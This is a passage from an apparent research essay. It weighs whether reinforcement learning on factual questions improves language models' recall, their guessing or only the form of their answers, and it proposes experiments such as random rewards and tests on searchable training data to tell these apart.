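Despite these objections, guessing is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B failed about 70 of every 100 test questions from Natural Questions, and training raised the number it answered correctly by 16. To gain that many by guessing alone, it would have to guess correctly on about 23% of the questions it had failed, after subtracting any right answers it lost.

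Gu and colleagues provide a rough comparison, having tested a 1.9-billion-parameter model on questions from the same set whose answers they couldn't find in its training data. It got 0.8% right. That model is smaller than Llama, didn't get the kind of training Yang and colleagues used, and had to match the reference wording, so its score may understate how well Llama could guess. But the gap between 0.8% and 23% is large.

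Accuracy also usually rose when Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, except when SimpleQA was involved. Answers that are common in one dataset should be less useful in another, so this counts against the idea that the models mainly learned which answers were common. It is weaker evidence against a change in the form of their answers, because all the datasets ask for short answers, and learning how much detail to give would help with each.

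Training repaired failures more often when the right answer had been more frequent beforehand, which also fits the account. This pattern is most convincing for questions that a model had already answered correctly in at least half of its 128 attempts, because luck is a poor explanation for that many successes unless there are very few plausible answers. Luck is a good explanation for one correct answer in 128 attempts. The account could therefore be right about much of the overall gain and still be wrong about Larkfield.

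### Experiments that could decide

Several experiments could separate recall from guessing and from changes in form:

| Experiment | If training improves recall | If it improves guessing | If it improves form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on events after the training data ends | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Mark answers against a similar question about another subject | Little change | More accidental matches | Little change |
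| Mark old and new answers again, accepting less detail | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Reward only the form of the answer | Little gain | Little gain | Most of the gain |
| Compare facts present in the training data with absent ones | Gain only for facts present | Gain for both | Gain mainly for facts present |

A further check would be to ask the model about made-up folk trios before and after training. This would show whether it had come to link Larkfield with the real trio or had just started to name Larkfield more often.

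Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models on text in which placeholders replaced most names. Without supporting documents, these models could recall almost no facts. Using one as the example of a model with no knowledge would lead us to underestimate how well an ordinary model can guess. A model trained this way has rarely seen the names of real record labels, so it would have little chance of naming Larkfield even by luck.

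Another approach is to repeat the reinforcement learning on earlier versions of the same model. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of instructions for practical tasks, found that this helped later versions much more than earlier ones. If the models had mainly learned a format, earlier versions should have gained nearly as much. For factual questions, the test could use a version saved before the model was trained on the relevant documents. That version might also be worse at following instructions, so the test would need a control group of facts that both versions had been trained on.

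### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers can also assign rewards at random. These rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any reliable improvement must come from what the model already has or from some other effect of training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this with mathematics. Random rewards raised the accuracy of a Qwen model on MATH-500, a widely used set of problems. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the same model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with none for a set of newer problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved accuracy but random rewards did not. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. If they are right, training can bring out stored material without teaching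 it, as the tail account requires.

Mao and colleagues' results complicate that explanation, because some of their runs with random rewards produced large gains on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The random tokens contained no answers to remember, so this training must have changed how the model approached mathematics problems in general.

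A version of this experiment with factual questions would therefore need careful interpretation. If random rewards worked as well as correct ones, the models couldn't have gained by learning which answers are common, but they might have improved either their recall or just the form of their answers. Rewarding form alone would help distinguish these possibilities. *Same Answer, New Box* cites a mathematics experiment in which rewarding a model just for putting an answer in a box produced about half the gain that rewarding correct answers did.

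### Facts that the training data never contained

The most direct test would use a model with searchable training data. Gu and colleagues have already done much of the preparation. They searched the roughly 97 million public web documents used to train nanochat, a family of small models, for answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and found supporting text for 66.2% of the questions. The same questions made up Yang and colleagues' test set before filtering.

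The 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 19.6% of the supported questions correctly, compared with 0.8% of the unsupported ones. In the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers supported by more than 50 documents as for those supported by one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got less than 0.5% of even the supported questions right, so a model may be unable to recall a fact that appears in its training data.

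One could train a larger nanochat model with Yang and colleagues' method and compare its gains on the supported and unsupported questions. The gain on the unsupported questions would give an estimate of how much guessing had improved. Some questions may be wrongly labeled unsupported, because the search examined only the 100 best-matching documents for each question and could have missed support worded differently. The answers in one group may also be easier to guess, so the comparison should match questions by type and by number of plausible answers.

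Even before further training, the same two groups of questions could show whether rare right answers are more common for facts the model had read. The biographies planted in the Hubble models' training data would allow the same test with invented facts.
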